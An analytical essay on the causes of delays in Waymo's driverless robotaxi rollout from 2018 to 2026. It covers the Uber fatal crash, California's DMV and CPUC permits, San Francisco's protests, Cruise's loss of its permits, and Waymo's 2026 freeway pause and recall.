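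The remaining explanations are unfinished technology, caution and fear of the consequences of a crash. In December 2018, Waymo publicly explained that it was "proceeding carefully with the comfort and convenience of our riders in mind" because self-driving was new to many people. *Drivers Needed* (Stern, 2018), an article in the *Phoenix New Times*, reports that in background conversations with a reporter, Waymo played down safety concerns but admitted it would not have a fully driverless service for a long time. Its cars could take too long to merge when other drivers were assertive, and they slowed for no good reason when unsure whether a person or object on the pavement mattered. They had difficulty with hand signals, and mapping private property such as the car park of a large venue was a continuing problem.

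These faults make comfort a plausible reason to keep a driver, who can take over when the car hesitates to merge. But they are also faults in the technology. In March, Krafcik had been confident that the cars could operate safely in virtually any situation where Waymo would use them. If he had been right, the company could have removed the drivers and accepted some complaints about slow merging.

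Waymo's reports to California roughly indicate how much its cars still had to improve. Stern notes that in 2017 a human had to intervene once every 5,600 miles. If the 20,000 Jaguars had arrived and each had driven 100 miles a day, the fleet would have covered two million miles daily and needed about 360 interventions at the 2017 rate. Waymo maintained that many interventions did not prevent anything unsafe, and a cautious company may intervene more often than a careless one. The cars presumably also improved during 2018. But even after a tenfold improvement, the fleet would have needed about 36 interventions a day, with no one in the driver's seat to make them.

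The low mileage also suggests that the cars were not ready. Waymo had logged 74,000 driverless miles by September 2020, an average of no more than about 70 a day for the whole fleet since the first Chandler test, although Arizona did not limit driverless mileage. In late 2018, Stern watched eight self-driving cars arrive at the Chandler depot over about half an hour, and all had backup drivers.

California's rules were much stricter than Arizona's. In October 2018 its DMV gave Waymo a permit to test without a driver in the car, the only one the state had issued. More than a year later Waymo had not begun such testing, according to the NTSB, and it was barely using its freedom in Arizona. This would make sense if the same software was limiting the company in both states, but a strict internal standard would have had much the same effect.

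Waymo itself limited even the October 2020 opening. It planned to bring back rides with an operator later that year, partly to serve a larger area, so the cars were driving alone in only part of the area they could cover with an operator. The pandemic also affected the timing. When Waymo resumed service, it had not finished installing barriers between the front seats and the passengers, so rides without an employee in front were easier to offer. That may have hastened the switch to fully driverless rides, though Waymo would probably not have made it with cars it did not trust.

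On this evidence, most of the delay happened because the technology fell short of the plan. Waymo announced a date and nobody prevented it from launching, but its cars were not good enough in time. Caution also played a part, because Waymo chose to keep drivers in its cars and break its most conspicuous promise while the world's press watched. That choice is to its credit, but it is different from holding back a finished product, as Google had arguably done with the freeway feature.

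### Uber under the same rules

Companies testing in Arizona could behave very differently from one another. In September and October 2017, Uber cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, although the cars still depended on a human to prevent crashes. During the same weeks, a few miles away in Chandler, Waymo moved its employee from the front seat to the back. Uber had given its operators a tablet that made it simpler to record events, and it told investigators that using one person per car allowed it to run more cars.

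On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself at 45 mph along North Mill Avenue in Tempe. Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed what followed:

- 5.6 seconds before impact, the system detected Herzberg. It classified her first as a vehicle, and at other moments as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not predict her path correctly.
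- 1.2 seconds before impact, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash, even though it might have made the crash less severe. It relied on the operator to act.
- About one second before impact, the operator looked up. She had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.
- The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her. The operator had begun to steer 0.02 seconds earlier.

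The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking could have provided further protection, but Uber had set them to switch off whenever its system was driving. In a later simulation with new software, Uber found that the car would have recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. It rarely checked the recordings from the cameras pointed at its operators. The division knew about the danger because it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, dismissing nine and retraining the other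 nine.

Google had seen the same inattention in its commuters and had written about it publicly in 2015. Waymo still faced this risk, because for years after the freeway trial its test cars relied on people to watch an automated system, and training and supervision can reduce inattention but not eliminate it.

Arizona's rules did little to distinguish a careful company from a careless one. The order of March 1, 2018, took effect less than three weeks before Uber's fatal crash and required a statement only for cars with nobody inside, which the state assumed were the dangerous ones. Uber's cars always had an operator, including the one in the crash, so Uber filed nothing. The NTSB listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor and urged the state to make companies apply for permission and explain how they would deal with inattentive operators. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation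 Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* also faulted the company, the operator and the state.

Uber stopped testing on public roads everywhere the day after the crash. Ducey had the state suspend Uber's testing on March 26, a week later, so at first the order only forbade what the company had already stopped doing. The order might have constrained Uber later if the company had wanted to return, but it closed its Tempe operation in May. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, it used two operators per car and drove only a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Pennsylvania's guidelines would have allowed one operator at that speed.

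Both companies worked under the same orders, so the orders cannot explain the difference between them. But the comparison is uneven, because federal investigators examined Uber's internal records after a death, while most of what is known about Waymo's practices in those years comes from Waymo. Waymo's 74,000 driverless miles are also far too few to show how safe its cars were.

### Whether the crash also slowed Waymo

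Brad Templeton, who had worked on Google's self-driving team in its early years, wrote in Robohub's *Waymo soft launches in Phoenix, but…* (2018) that the December launch was a step down from what people had expected, and that the Uber death was a good reason for it. He argued that the crash had used up the public's tolerance for mistakes and that Waymo could not risk one in the same area, especially by removing its safety drivers too early. He suspected that the company had seriously discussed not launching in Phoenix at all. Templeton knew the field well, but he had left the company and was guessing from outside.

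The argument is plausible. Ducey was about as friendly a governor as the industry could hope for, and even he suspended a company within eight days of a death. Waymo could reasonably expect the same after a fatal crash of its own, and much worse publicity if the driver's seat had been empty, so it had reason to become more careful even without a new rule.

The dates fit less well with the idea that the crash changed Waymo's plans. The *New York Times* article that reported Krafcik's confidence appeared on March 27, nine days after Herzberg's death and one day after Uber's suspension. Waymo announced the Jaguar order that month and the minivans in May. If the crash did change its plans, the change either came later or wasn't visible in its announcements of these very expensive orders. In December, the company explained itself to Stern by talking about merging, hand signals and car parks.

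Waymo's launch video showed one of its cars on North Mill Avenue, about 1,100 feet from where Herzberg died. The company told Templeton this was unintentional. This small detail does not suggest that the crash determined every decision about the launch.

Templeton also thought Waymo might not miss its target by much, but it missed by 21 months. Fear after the crash could explain a cautious launch in December 2018. It less convincingly explains why at least nine rides in ten still had an employee at the wheel in 2020, when Arizona had added no new obstacle and Uber had long since left the state. The crash probably made Waymo less willing to risk using cars that were not ready, but the company would have had to wait for better ones anyway.

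## California's permits, San Francisco's opposition and Cruise, 2015–2026

California took longer than Arizona to accept cars with nobody inside. On December 16, 2015, two months after Google's driverless trip in Austin, the DMV published draft rules for automated cars for public use. Each car would need a licensed driver with an extra certificate, who would watch the system at all times and take over immediately if it failed. The draft excluded cars that could drive with nobody inside because, according to the DMV's *Summary of Draft Autonomous Vehicles Deployment Regulations* (2015), companies first needed more experience testing them on public roads.

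California's draft rules would have kept Google's small prototype off the market because it had no steering wheel or brake pedal. Google said it was "gravely disappointed" (Korosec, 2015). Chris Urmson, who directed the project, called the draft "perplexing" and objected that it excluded people who cannot drive (Fortune, 2016).

Google had good reason to complain. Its commuter trial had shown that people stop watching the road when a car drives itself, yet the DMV's proposal relied on them to stay alert. California also did not yet allow driverless tests, so companies could get the experience the DMV wanted only in other states. But Google had little driverless experience beyond the Austin trip, which was thin evidence for opening the technology to everyone.

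The draft never took effect. In October 2016 the DMV proposed allowing cars with neither a driver nor a steering wheel if manufacturers got approval from local authorities. Fortune (2016) noted that this condition could prevent tests of a car that travels from one area to another, and reported that Ron Medford, the project's director of safety, called it "unworkable". The final rules took effect on April 2, 2018 and required companies only to notify local authorities in writing. If the DMV had kept the 2016 condition, San Francisco might later have had something close to a veto.

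The dispute probably did not delay Google much. The company hoped to put its prototypes on the market by 2020, according to Korosec, and the final rules came well before that. Until the rules came, Waymo could not test driverless cars in its home state, but it was not ready to do so in Arizona until October 2017. California therefore delayed Waymo's driverless testing by about a year at most.

### The October 2018 permit

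On October 30, 2018, Waymo became the first company with permission to test cars in California without a driver. Shepardson and Sage (2018) reported in *Waymo gets first California OK for driverless testing without backup driver* that the permit covered about three dozen cars. It allowed testing in parts of five cities and towns around Waymo's headquarters in Mountain View, by day and night, in fog and light rain, on roads with speed limits up to 65 mph. Waymo (2018) said it would begin "gradually" on city streets in a limited area.

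Waymo did not begin driverless operation in California until 41 months after it received the permit. It reported no driverless miles in the state for 2019, according to The Robot Report's *Self-driving vehicles drove nearly 2.9M test miles in California*. Hawkins's *Fewer robot cars are driving more miles in California* reports none for 2021 and says that Waymo had yet to start in early 2022. *Waymo begins fully driverless robotaxi rides in SF* (Wessling, 2022) dates the first rides, which were for employees, to March 30, 2022.

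The gap is shorter for San Francisco, because the 2018 permit did not cover the city and Waymo had to ask the DMV to extend it there. But Waymo could have sent an empty car around Mountain View at any time in those years.

The pandemic does not explain the wait, because Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, moved ahead during it. Cruise received the same kind of permit in October 2020 and drove 6,365 driverless miles in California during 2021. Fortune (2022) reported that it then began offering San Francisco residents night-time rides a few weeks before Waymo's employees took theirs. Cruise was bolder and launched under the same rules, but it used its own cars and software, so its launch does not prove that Waymo's were ready.

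Waymo's test vehicles in California disengaged, meaning that a human took over from the system, 292 times in 2.3 million miles in 2021, up from 21 times in about 629,000 miles the year before. Waymo attributed the increase to the introduction of the Jaguar I-Pace. Hawkins warns that comparisons between companies are unreliable because each has wide discretion over when to disengage, but a nearly fourfold rise in one company's rate probably means something. Cruise looked much better, with 20 disengagements in 876,000 miles, but its later history is a good reason not to trust the comparison.

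Much of the wait, at least in its last year or so, therefore seems to have been because the technology was not ready. Waymo probably also had a stricter standard for "ready" than Cruise did. Permits do not explain the wait, except perhaps for a short time at the end, when Waymo had chosen to start in San Francisco.

### What each agency checks

A robotaxi company in California needs more than permission to test without a driver. The DMV issues three kinds of permit and the CPUC four. The DMV's deployment permit allows a company to offer its technology commercially, outside a test programme. A company may carry passengers under a CPUC pilot permit, but it needs a CPUC deployment permit to charge them.

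| Permit | What it lets the company do | When Waymo received it |
|---|---|---|
| DMV testing with a driver | Test with someone ready to take over | 2014 |
| DMV driverless testing | Test with nobody in the car ready to take over | October 2018 |
| DMV deployment | Offer the technology commercially | September 2021 |
| CPUC pilot with a driver | Carry passengers free, with a safety driver | July 2019 |
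| CPUC deployment with a driver | Charge fares, with a safety driver | February 2022 |
| CPUC driverless pilot | Carry passengers free, without a safety driver | November 2022 |
| CPUC driverless deployment | Charge fares, without a safety driver | August 2023 |

The CPUC dates come from Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which appears to list the two 2022 permits in the wrong order. Wessling reported in March 2022 that Waymo could already charge for rides with a safety driver.

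To get a deployment permit, a company must describe its operational design domain and the conditions its cars cannot handle. It must certify that the cars can obey traffic law, and that it has tested them and is satisfied they are safe. It also needs a plan for dealing with police and fire crews, and $5 million in insurance or a bond, according to the California DMV (2021).

The CPUC requires a company that wants to charge for driverless rides to get the DMV's permit first, and then to run at least one representative vehicle on California's roads for 30 days. The main document in the CPUC application is a Passenger Safety Plan, which explains how the company will protect its riders. It covers, for example, what staff will do if somebody threatens a passenger, how they will handle complaints, and how a blind person can find the car.

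The company submits this plan with an "advice letter", a formal request for approval. The CPUC's commissioners vote on the first letter. For later ones, staff can decide whether the change fits what the commissioners have already authorised. Anyone may protest within 20 days, but only on certain grounds, such as a material error in the letter or a breach of the law. Protesters cannot rely on disagreement with the CPUC's policy or reopen its earlier orders.

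The CPUC leaves driving safety to the DMV. When it created its driverless programme in 2020, it set no performance targets, preferring to collect data until the industry was more mature. The DMV did not require companies to report cars that stalled in traffic and had to be retrieved, the problem San Francisco complained about most. It learned of such incidents from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

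### San Francisco asks for stages

In late May 2022, San Francisco's emergency managers began to notice 911 calls about driverless cars stopped in traffic lanes, some for a few minutes and others for hours. Most of the incidents reported that year involved Cruise. On December 12, 2022, just after it started carrying the public without a driver, Waymo asked the CPUC for permission to charge for such rides. Its request covered nearly every street in the city, at all hours, with no limit on the number of cars.

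The city's transport agency, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), protested in January 2023 together with the county transportation authority and the mayor's disability office. They did not oppose a paid Waymo service. SFMTA's *Protest of Waymo LLC Tier 3 Advice Letter (0001)* (2023) praises the company for seeking the city's advice and for helping riders walk to safer pick-up points. But the agencies wanted Waymo to grow in stages, and they asked the CPUC to impose four conditions:

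- Companies would report new data on how their cars affected traffic and public transport.
- The data would be public, with at least 30 days for review before each approval or expansion.
- Paid service downtown and in weekday rush hours would come only after several months of substantial operation elsewhere without significant disruption.
- The fleet would grow in limited steps, such as 100, 200 and then 400 cars.

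The city admitted that it had little evidence against Waymo in particular. It had received few complaints about Waymo's cars but could not tell whether they drove better than Cruise's or drove less, because both companies had asked the CPUC to keep basic operating data confidential.

In its January 30 reply, Waymo argued that the city was trying to reopen settled policy, which a protest may not do, and that the DMV had already approved where and when its cars could drive. Cruise's first paid driverless service had run only late at night in parts of the city, but Waymo called those limits irrelevant to its own application. It also said cities could deal with disruption through ordinary traffic enforcement.

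That last argument was flawed because police could not cite a driverless car for a moving violation under California law at the time, as the city pointed out in May. Officers have been able to issue notices of noncompliance only since 2026.

By May the city had more complaints about Waymo. SFMTA's *San Francisco Comments on the Draft Resolution* (2023) counts 5 reported incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars in January, 34 in March and 30 in April. Cruise had 19, 59 and 57 in the same months. The Waymo counts are hard to interpret, because the company was driving much more by then and people may have become more likely to report what they saw. One Waymo car had driven into a construction site and stopped just short of an open trench where city employees were working. Another had blocked a fire engine, which is serious however many miles the fleet had driven.

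The city's weakest argument was its claim that Waymo's cars appeared to be involved in injury crashes more often than average human drivers. The California Public Utilities Commission noted in *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) that the city had extrapolated from about 1.9 million miles to 100 million and compared the result with a national average that included very different roads. The commission also looked at the four collisions the city seemed to mean, all of which happened with a safety driver present. In three, another vehicle had hit the Waymo car from behind, and in the fourth nothing had touched the Waymo car, according to Waymo.

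The CPUC took the reports of blocked streets more seriously and called them concerning, but it described them as "anecdotes" that were not robust enough to change its decision. It referred the city to a separate process for setting new reporting rules. This was hard on the city, which had asked for systematic data before the approval because it had only anecdotes. The CPUC could answer that its 2020 rules did not make approval depend on such data, and that changing them during a company's application would be unfair to that company.

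The city also argued that the CPUC had the legal authority to set a lower limit on Waymo's service than the DMV had approved, because it shared responsibility for public safety. The CPUC refused to limit the fleet or alter an operational design domain that the DMV had approved. On August 10, 2023, it approved paid driverless service throughout San Francisco at all hours. It expected Waymo "to be thoughtful in how it chooses to operate".

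San Francisco asked the CPUC to suspend the approval and rehear the case. SFMTA argued that the informal advice-letter procedure was unsuitable for such a decision. In November 2023 the CPUC modified the resolution but kept the approval in place, and it relied on that approval when it let Waymo expand in 2024.

The city's opposition delayed Waymo, though probably not by much. The CPUC extended the deadline for protests by about two weeks at the city's request. The agency published a draft approval on May 11 and had to allow 30 days for review, so the commissioners could have voted in mid-June, but they voted about two months after that. The dispute may well have contributed to that delay, but Waymo received everything it had asked for.

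### Cruise under the same permission

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved Cruise's expansion on the same day as Waymo's and in almost the same words. It found that Cruise had met the commission's requirements and could carry paying passengers throughout the city at all hours. Cruise had told the CPUC that its fleet would start at 100 cars, and SFMTA (2023) complained that any growth after that would be at the company's "sole discretion".

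Within days, one Cruise car got stuck in wet concrete and another collided with a fire engine. On August 18, eight days after the vote, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, as Axios' *Robotaxis face challenges amid expansion in San Francisco* (2023) reported. Cruise agreed. The DMV had to ask because its rules at the time only allowed it to suspend or revoke a permit, and it did not want to do either.

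On October 2, a human driver struck a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing a video before it showed the dragging. Cruise never regained the permits. General Motors later stopped paying for the robotaxi service, and in February 2025 the company announced that it would not return.

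Permits explain very little of the difference between Cruise and Waymo. Both could charge fares across San Francisco from the same day, and the CPUC capped neither company's fleet. Cruise lost its permission because of how its car behaved after a collision and how the company described that behaviour to officials. Waymo's readiness reviews may have prevented similar failures, but it could also have been lucky. The city's incident counts cannot settle this without each company's mileage.

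The DMV's earlier limits explain the companies' behaviour even less well. On September 30, 2021, the DMV gave both companies deployment permits. Cruise could drive only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph, in light rain and light fog. Waymo could drive on roads with speed limits of up to 65 mph and in heavier rain. Cruise used its narrower permit sooner, while Waymo had not yet carried anyone in California without a driver.

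State approval also did not reliably show which company was safe. The CPUC found Cruise's passenger plan satisfactory 53 days before a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. It had examined Cruise's procedures for passengers, but the person injured was outside the car and the fault lay in the driving, which the CPUC leaves to the DMV. The DMV had relied largely on Cruise's own certifications.

San Francisco's conditions would have kept Cruise's service smaller while the city collected evidence, if the CPUC had accepted them. After the vote, city supervisor Aaron Peskin still wanted growth to depend on "meeting performance benchmarks", according to Axios' *San Francisco city officials want to halt robotaxi expansion* (2023). The article also gives the SFMTA's count of nearly 600 incidents with driverless cars since June 2022. Expanding in stages would not necessarily have prevented the October crash,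 because even one car can drag a pedestrian, but it would have exposed fewer cars to such a situation before anyone discovered the fault.

The same conditions would have constrained Waymo, at least its income. Its free service already ran day and night in every neighbourhood, and the city asked only that paid rides stay out of downtown and the rush hour at first. Waymo could presumably have kept offering free rides at those places and times.

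Waymo had a strong reason to be careful after a single crash, badly handled, ended Cruise's driverless service in California within weeks. But Waymo (2023) had said before the crash, on the day of the August vote, that it would admit new riders gradually. Cruise's experience may have slowed the rollout further.

### Whose clock ran longer

Waymo has sent the CPUC four advice letters about paid driverless service. The table shows separately how long Waymo took to file after the DMV's approval and how long the CPUC took to decide.

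| Area | DMV approval | Waymo's letter | CPUC approval | Waymo's days | CPUC's days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | September 30, 2021 | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | Up to 438 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 11, 2024 | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 8 | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | March 17, 2025 | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 9 | 54 |
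| Much more of Northern and Southern California, including Sacramento and San Diego | November 21, 2025 | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 68 | 198 |

For the last three letters, the CPUC took 294 days in total and Waymo 85. The state's true share is larger, because these figures leave out the time the DMV spent on each application before it said yes. (Waymo's own filing dates the third approval to May 1, 2025, which would take 18 days off the CPUC's total.)

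The 438 days before the first letter are harder to attribute to either the company or the regulators. The DMV did not specify in its September 2021 announcement whether Waymo's deployment permit already covered cars with no safety driver. If the permit did not cover them, Waymo needed another approval before it could apply to the CPUC. In either case, Waymo gave no driverless rides in the state during the first six months of that period, so it could hardly have been waiting for permission to charge for them.

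During the California Public Utilities Commission's first and longest review, which took 241 days, Waymo was already carrying members of the public around San Francisco in driverless cars. Its driverless pilot permit covered the whole city, parts of Daly City and the towns near Waymo's headquarters, according to the commission's *CPUC Approves New Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Service Under Pilot Program*. The review delayed fares and may have slowed growth, since a company has little reason to add cars that earn nothing, but it did not keep Waymo from learning how its cars drove in the city.

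Waymo began charging riders within weeks of being allowed to, but it kept a waiting list until June 2024. Waymo (2024) says that nearly 300,000 people had signed up since the list first opened. For ten months, the company had an unlimited permit and far more interested customers than it served. Its own limit on riders lasted longer than the CPUC's review. Waymo described admitting riders slowly as responsible growth, but a shortage of cars would have produced the same waiting list.

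The second and third reviews were too short to slow the rollout much. Five local organizations protested the Los Angeles expansion, including the city's transport department, San Mateo County and a San Francisco taxi drivers' alliance. San Mateo County complained that Waymo had not spoken to its leaders or staff, then acknowledged that the company had met three of its supervisors and the county executive. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002* (2024) found that none of the five protests had valid grounds. Staff approved the letter after 42 days, and the commissioners upheld the decision that June. By November 2025, Los Angeles was one of five cities where Waymo offered driverless rides, according to CBS News.

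The fourth review took almost five times as long as the second. Protests are unlikely to be the main reason, since it drew only two, both from San Diego's transit system. A more likely reason is a power cut that hit San Francisco in December 2025, a month after the DMV approved the larger area. Traffic lights went out across the city and Waymo cars stopped on the roads. The cars eventually finished their trips and returned to their depot, and Waymo has since updated the software to handle dark traffic signals better.

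On May 1, 2026, 93 days after receiving Waymo's letter, the CPUC's staff asked the company how it protects riders and the public during major disruptions, and how it keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars. Waymo answered in two weeks, describing its incident teams and the ways it restricts its cars during an emergency. Nobody protested the additional material, but staff took another 91 days to approve the letter. The letter also covered a much larger territory and a new vehicle, the Ojai, so the power cut may not explain the whole delay.

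The power cut may have slowed Waymo as well. Waymo had filed its two previous letters within nine days of the DMV's approval, but took 68 days to file this one. In the revised safety plan, it describes a team that prepares for events affecting the whole fleet, and says it is looking for ways to coordinate more closely with local emergency managers. Waymo may have delayed filing to include its response to the power cut, though the new vehicle would also have required extra pages.

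San Diego best supports the claim that the CPUC held Waymo back, because rides began there soon after the approval. In San Francisco, Waymo's own preparation and waiting list each lasted longer than the agency's review.

The permits now leave Waymo wide discretion. Its approved domain in January 2026 included every type of road, every speed limit and all weather except widespread snow or ice on the road. Waymo says it plans to continue with "incremental expansion" within that domain, but this is its own commitment, and California does not specify how large each increment may be.

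### The rules of April 2026

The failures of 2023 and 2025 showed that state officials could not easily learn how often driverless cars blocked the road, and that they had no formal response milder than taking away a permit. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV had acted formally against only two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai, since it first allowed testing. It penalised Pony.ai after one of the company's test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021.

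The legislature passed a law on emergencies and traffic violations in 2024, after San Francisco's public safety officials complained. The DMV published its first draft of broader rules in August 2024 and adopted the final version on April 28, 2026.

Companies must now report every time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and needs a human to drive it away, in person or remotely. The report includes how long the stop lasted, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at the same time, as they did in the power cut. San Francisco had asked for much of this data in January 2023. The DMV also extended its crash reporting to commercial services. These previously had to report crashes only to the federal government, although companies had sent the reports to the state anyway.

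The rules also make the route to a commercial service more gradual by requiring companies to test for a minimum distance at each stage before applying for the next. California had no such minimum before 2026. The California DMV announced that it is now 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks, a new category. Waymo had passed the light-vehicle minimum long before the change.

San Francisco did not get everything it wanted, because a company that has a permit can still add cars as fast as it likes unless the DMV intervenes. But the DMV can now intervene without closing the service, for example by shortening the hours, excluding a type of road or requiring a person in the car. The company can then submit data on how it has fixed the problem and ask the DMV to lift the restriction.

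These powers are milder than the old ones but may constrain Waymo more. Officials hesitated to suspend Cruise's whole service over a few blocked streets, and would presumably have hesitated longer over Waymo, which was carrying more than a million passengers a month in California by September 2025. Excluding its cars from one type of road is a much easier decision. Paoletto reported that the DMV did so in November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

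## Freeway driving, 2022–2026

For years, Waymo did less on freeways than California allowed. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and a year later the state's DMV ordered its driverless cars off every freeway in California. Freeway driving allows a closer comparison between Waymo's judgment and a regulator's than any other part of its service.

### Three years of unused permission

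California already allowed driverless cars on freeways in 2022, though this has to be pieced together from several documents. On November 18, 2022, the California Public Utilities Commission let Waymo carry passengers without a safety driver, free of charge, on public roads with posted speed limits of up to 65 mph. The CPUC did not mention freeways, but Waymo (2018) had described its first driverless test permit, which came from the DMV, as covering highways up to the same limit. On December 12, 2022, Waymo asked to charge for driverless rides on "freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, and other roadways", a list that SFMTA quoted in its protest. Waymo was asking to use a domain that the DMV had already approved. By January 2024 there is no doubt, because Waymo's *Advice Letter 0002 (Tier 2)* (2024) reproduces the domain the DMV approved that month, which lists freeways first among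 its road types.

Waymo's driverless cars were therefore almost certainly allowed on freeways by the end of 2022, nearly three years before the public could take freeway rides in them. San Francisco was not trying to keep Waymo off freeways either, since none of the four conditions it asked for singled them out.

The permission was of limited use at first. In 2022 Waymo could carry passengers without a driver around San Francisco and around its headquarters, but not on a stretch of the Peninsula between them. Freeways save the most time on longer trips, which became possible only as the state enlarged the permitted area, starting in March 2024. Counting from then, Waymo left a really useful permission unused for about 20 months.

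Phoenix is a clearer case because Arizona did not require Waymo to get permission before using freeways. Waymo had offered driverless rides to the public there since October 2020. By January 2024 the service covered 225 square miles and reached the airport, so riders had obvious uses for a faster route. Yet Waymo introduced freeway rides in Phoenix in the same month as in Los Angeles and the Bay Area. If California's permits had been the obstacle, Waymo could have opened the freeways in Phoenix years earlier.

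### From test drivers to employees to the public

Waymo tested its cars on California highways for years before the public rides began, a spokesperson told Paoletto. Next, it carried employees and their guests on freeways in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles for more than a year, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) puts the company's freeway experience at "millions of miles" but does not give the start date of the employee rides in each city. After those rides, Waymo offered freeway routes to some members of the public on some trips, and promised to add more riders over time.

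No authority had asked Waymo to carry only employees on freeways at first. Doing so keeps the mileage low, and employees are unlikely to post videos when something goes wrong. It does less to protect people outside the car, such as road workers. The software is the same whether the passenger is a Waymo engineer or a paying customer, so their protection comes from having fewer Waymo cars on the freeway while the company learns.

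Part of the wait was for practical preparation. InsideEVs' *Waymo Will Finally Let Its Cars Take The Freeway* reported that Waymo had to agree on procedures with the highway police in both states and install more chargers for its electric cars. The driving itself was also hard. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, described freeways as easy to learn but hard to master without a human as backup, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*.

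The hard part of freeway driving is deciding what the car should do when its software can't interpret a situation. At 65 mph, the car covers about 95 feet per second and has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph. On a residential street, it can stop and wait for help, holding up the traffic behind it, but stopping in a freeway lane may cause a crash.

eWeek reports that Waymo was the first company in the United States to offer the public fully driverless freeway rides. At the time, Tesla, a company not known for caution, still had human supervisors in its robotaxis. Since no bolder company had launched first, it is unlikely that Waymo was holding back a finished product. This doesn't prove that Waymo couldn't have launched earlier, because its rivals were also behind on ordinary streets.

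Within about six months of the November 2025 launch, Waymo cars had driven into closed freeway construction zones on at least three different days. The software was evidently not quite ready at launch, and it was presumably worse in 2022. This makes it even less likely that regulators were holding back software that was ready. Waymo decided when to end the wait by its own standard, which may have been too low.

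### Two stops in the spring of 2026

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed freeway ramp and into a construction zone. On April 19, five more cars did something similar. The Field Safety Committee began a series of meetings the next day, according to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its fleet learned about and responded to closures. Waymo has not said how many cars the restriction covered or how long it lasted.

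Those closures were planned in advance, so better information could keep cars away from them. The next failure came on May 18, when seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes under construction. Waymo told NHTSA that its software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes put more weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, a car might drive through a gap between cones to avoid another vehicle. Warning the fleet about closed ramps would not fix either problem.

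The committee met on May 19 and stopped freeway driving until Waymo had found the causes and dealt with them. Two days later the company confirmed the pause to Fox Business, saying that it was working "to integrate recent technical learnings into our software" (*Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). That wording understated the problem, which involved 13 cars in places where people might be working on foot.

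Waymo also said that its cars go through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. If so, the 13 entries between April 11 and May 18 amount to about one for every 29,000 trips through a zone. Most of those zones were probably on surface streets, though, so the rate on freeways must have been higher. The entries came in clusters, five on one day and seven on another. Waymo's cars share their software, so if one misreads a closure, every car that arrives can make the same mistake, whereas a human driver may well correctly read a row of cones that the previous driver misread.

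Pausing freeway rides had a downside for Waymo, which was aiming for a million paid rides a week by the end of the year (SFist, 2026). Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall* reported that riders said they had switched to Uber. SFist also quoted a passenger named Slade, who had felt "utterly helpless" during a freeway trip and wrote that the cars were not ready for highways.

The Safety Board considered the matter on June 1 and asked for more information about how the cars performed around construction. On June 8 it decided on a recall. The cars were already off the freeways, so the week's delay put nobody at risk. The recall covered all 3,871 Waymo cars that could drive on a freeway without a human. It did not include the company's newer, sixth-generation system, which had launched earlier in the year (The Washington Times, 2026). This implies that the newer system could not yet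 drive on freeways without a human, although California had approved Waymo's use of every type of road.

On June 16, Waymo began installing software meant to help its cars recognise construction zones, prioritise them over other hazards, and slow down whenever they detected that they might be inside one. The update also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in those zones. Staff would also identify planned closures better and could give more remote help to a car that had entered one.

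Freeway driving began to resume on June 25, 37 days after the committee had stopped it, and every driverless car had the update by June 29. Waymo reopened freeway rides to the public on July 29 in Phoenix, with Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Riders had to join an "interest list" and wait for approval. In the five weeks before public rides resumed, the cars presumably drove empty or with employees, much as they had before the first launch. By November, Waymo trusted the repair enough to drive on freeways in Austin as well, which had not been one of its freeway markets in the spring.

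### Whether the DMV had a part in the May stop

DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman, explaining the agency's November order, said that the latest incidents had come after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the events of May 18. In the statement, quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), Groveman did not say who had imposed the restrictions. If the DMV had imposed them, the May stop would be poor evidence of Waymo's own caution.

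The freeway restrictions were most likely Waymo's own decision. The company told NHTSA that its Field Safety Committee had imposed them, and misleading a federal agency in a recall report would have been a considerable risk. In June it said publicly that it had "voluntarily restricted freeway operations" and had notified state and federal regulators, a statement the DMV could easily have contradicted. The stop also took effect in Phoenix and Miami, where the DMV has no authority. There is no sign that Waymo needed the DMV's approval to resume in the summer. No DMV order from May has surfaced, whereas the November order came with public conditions.

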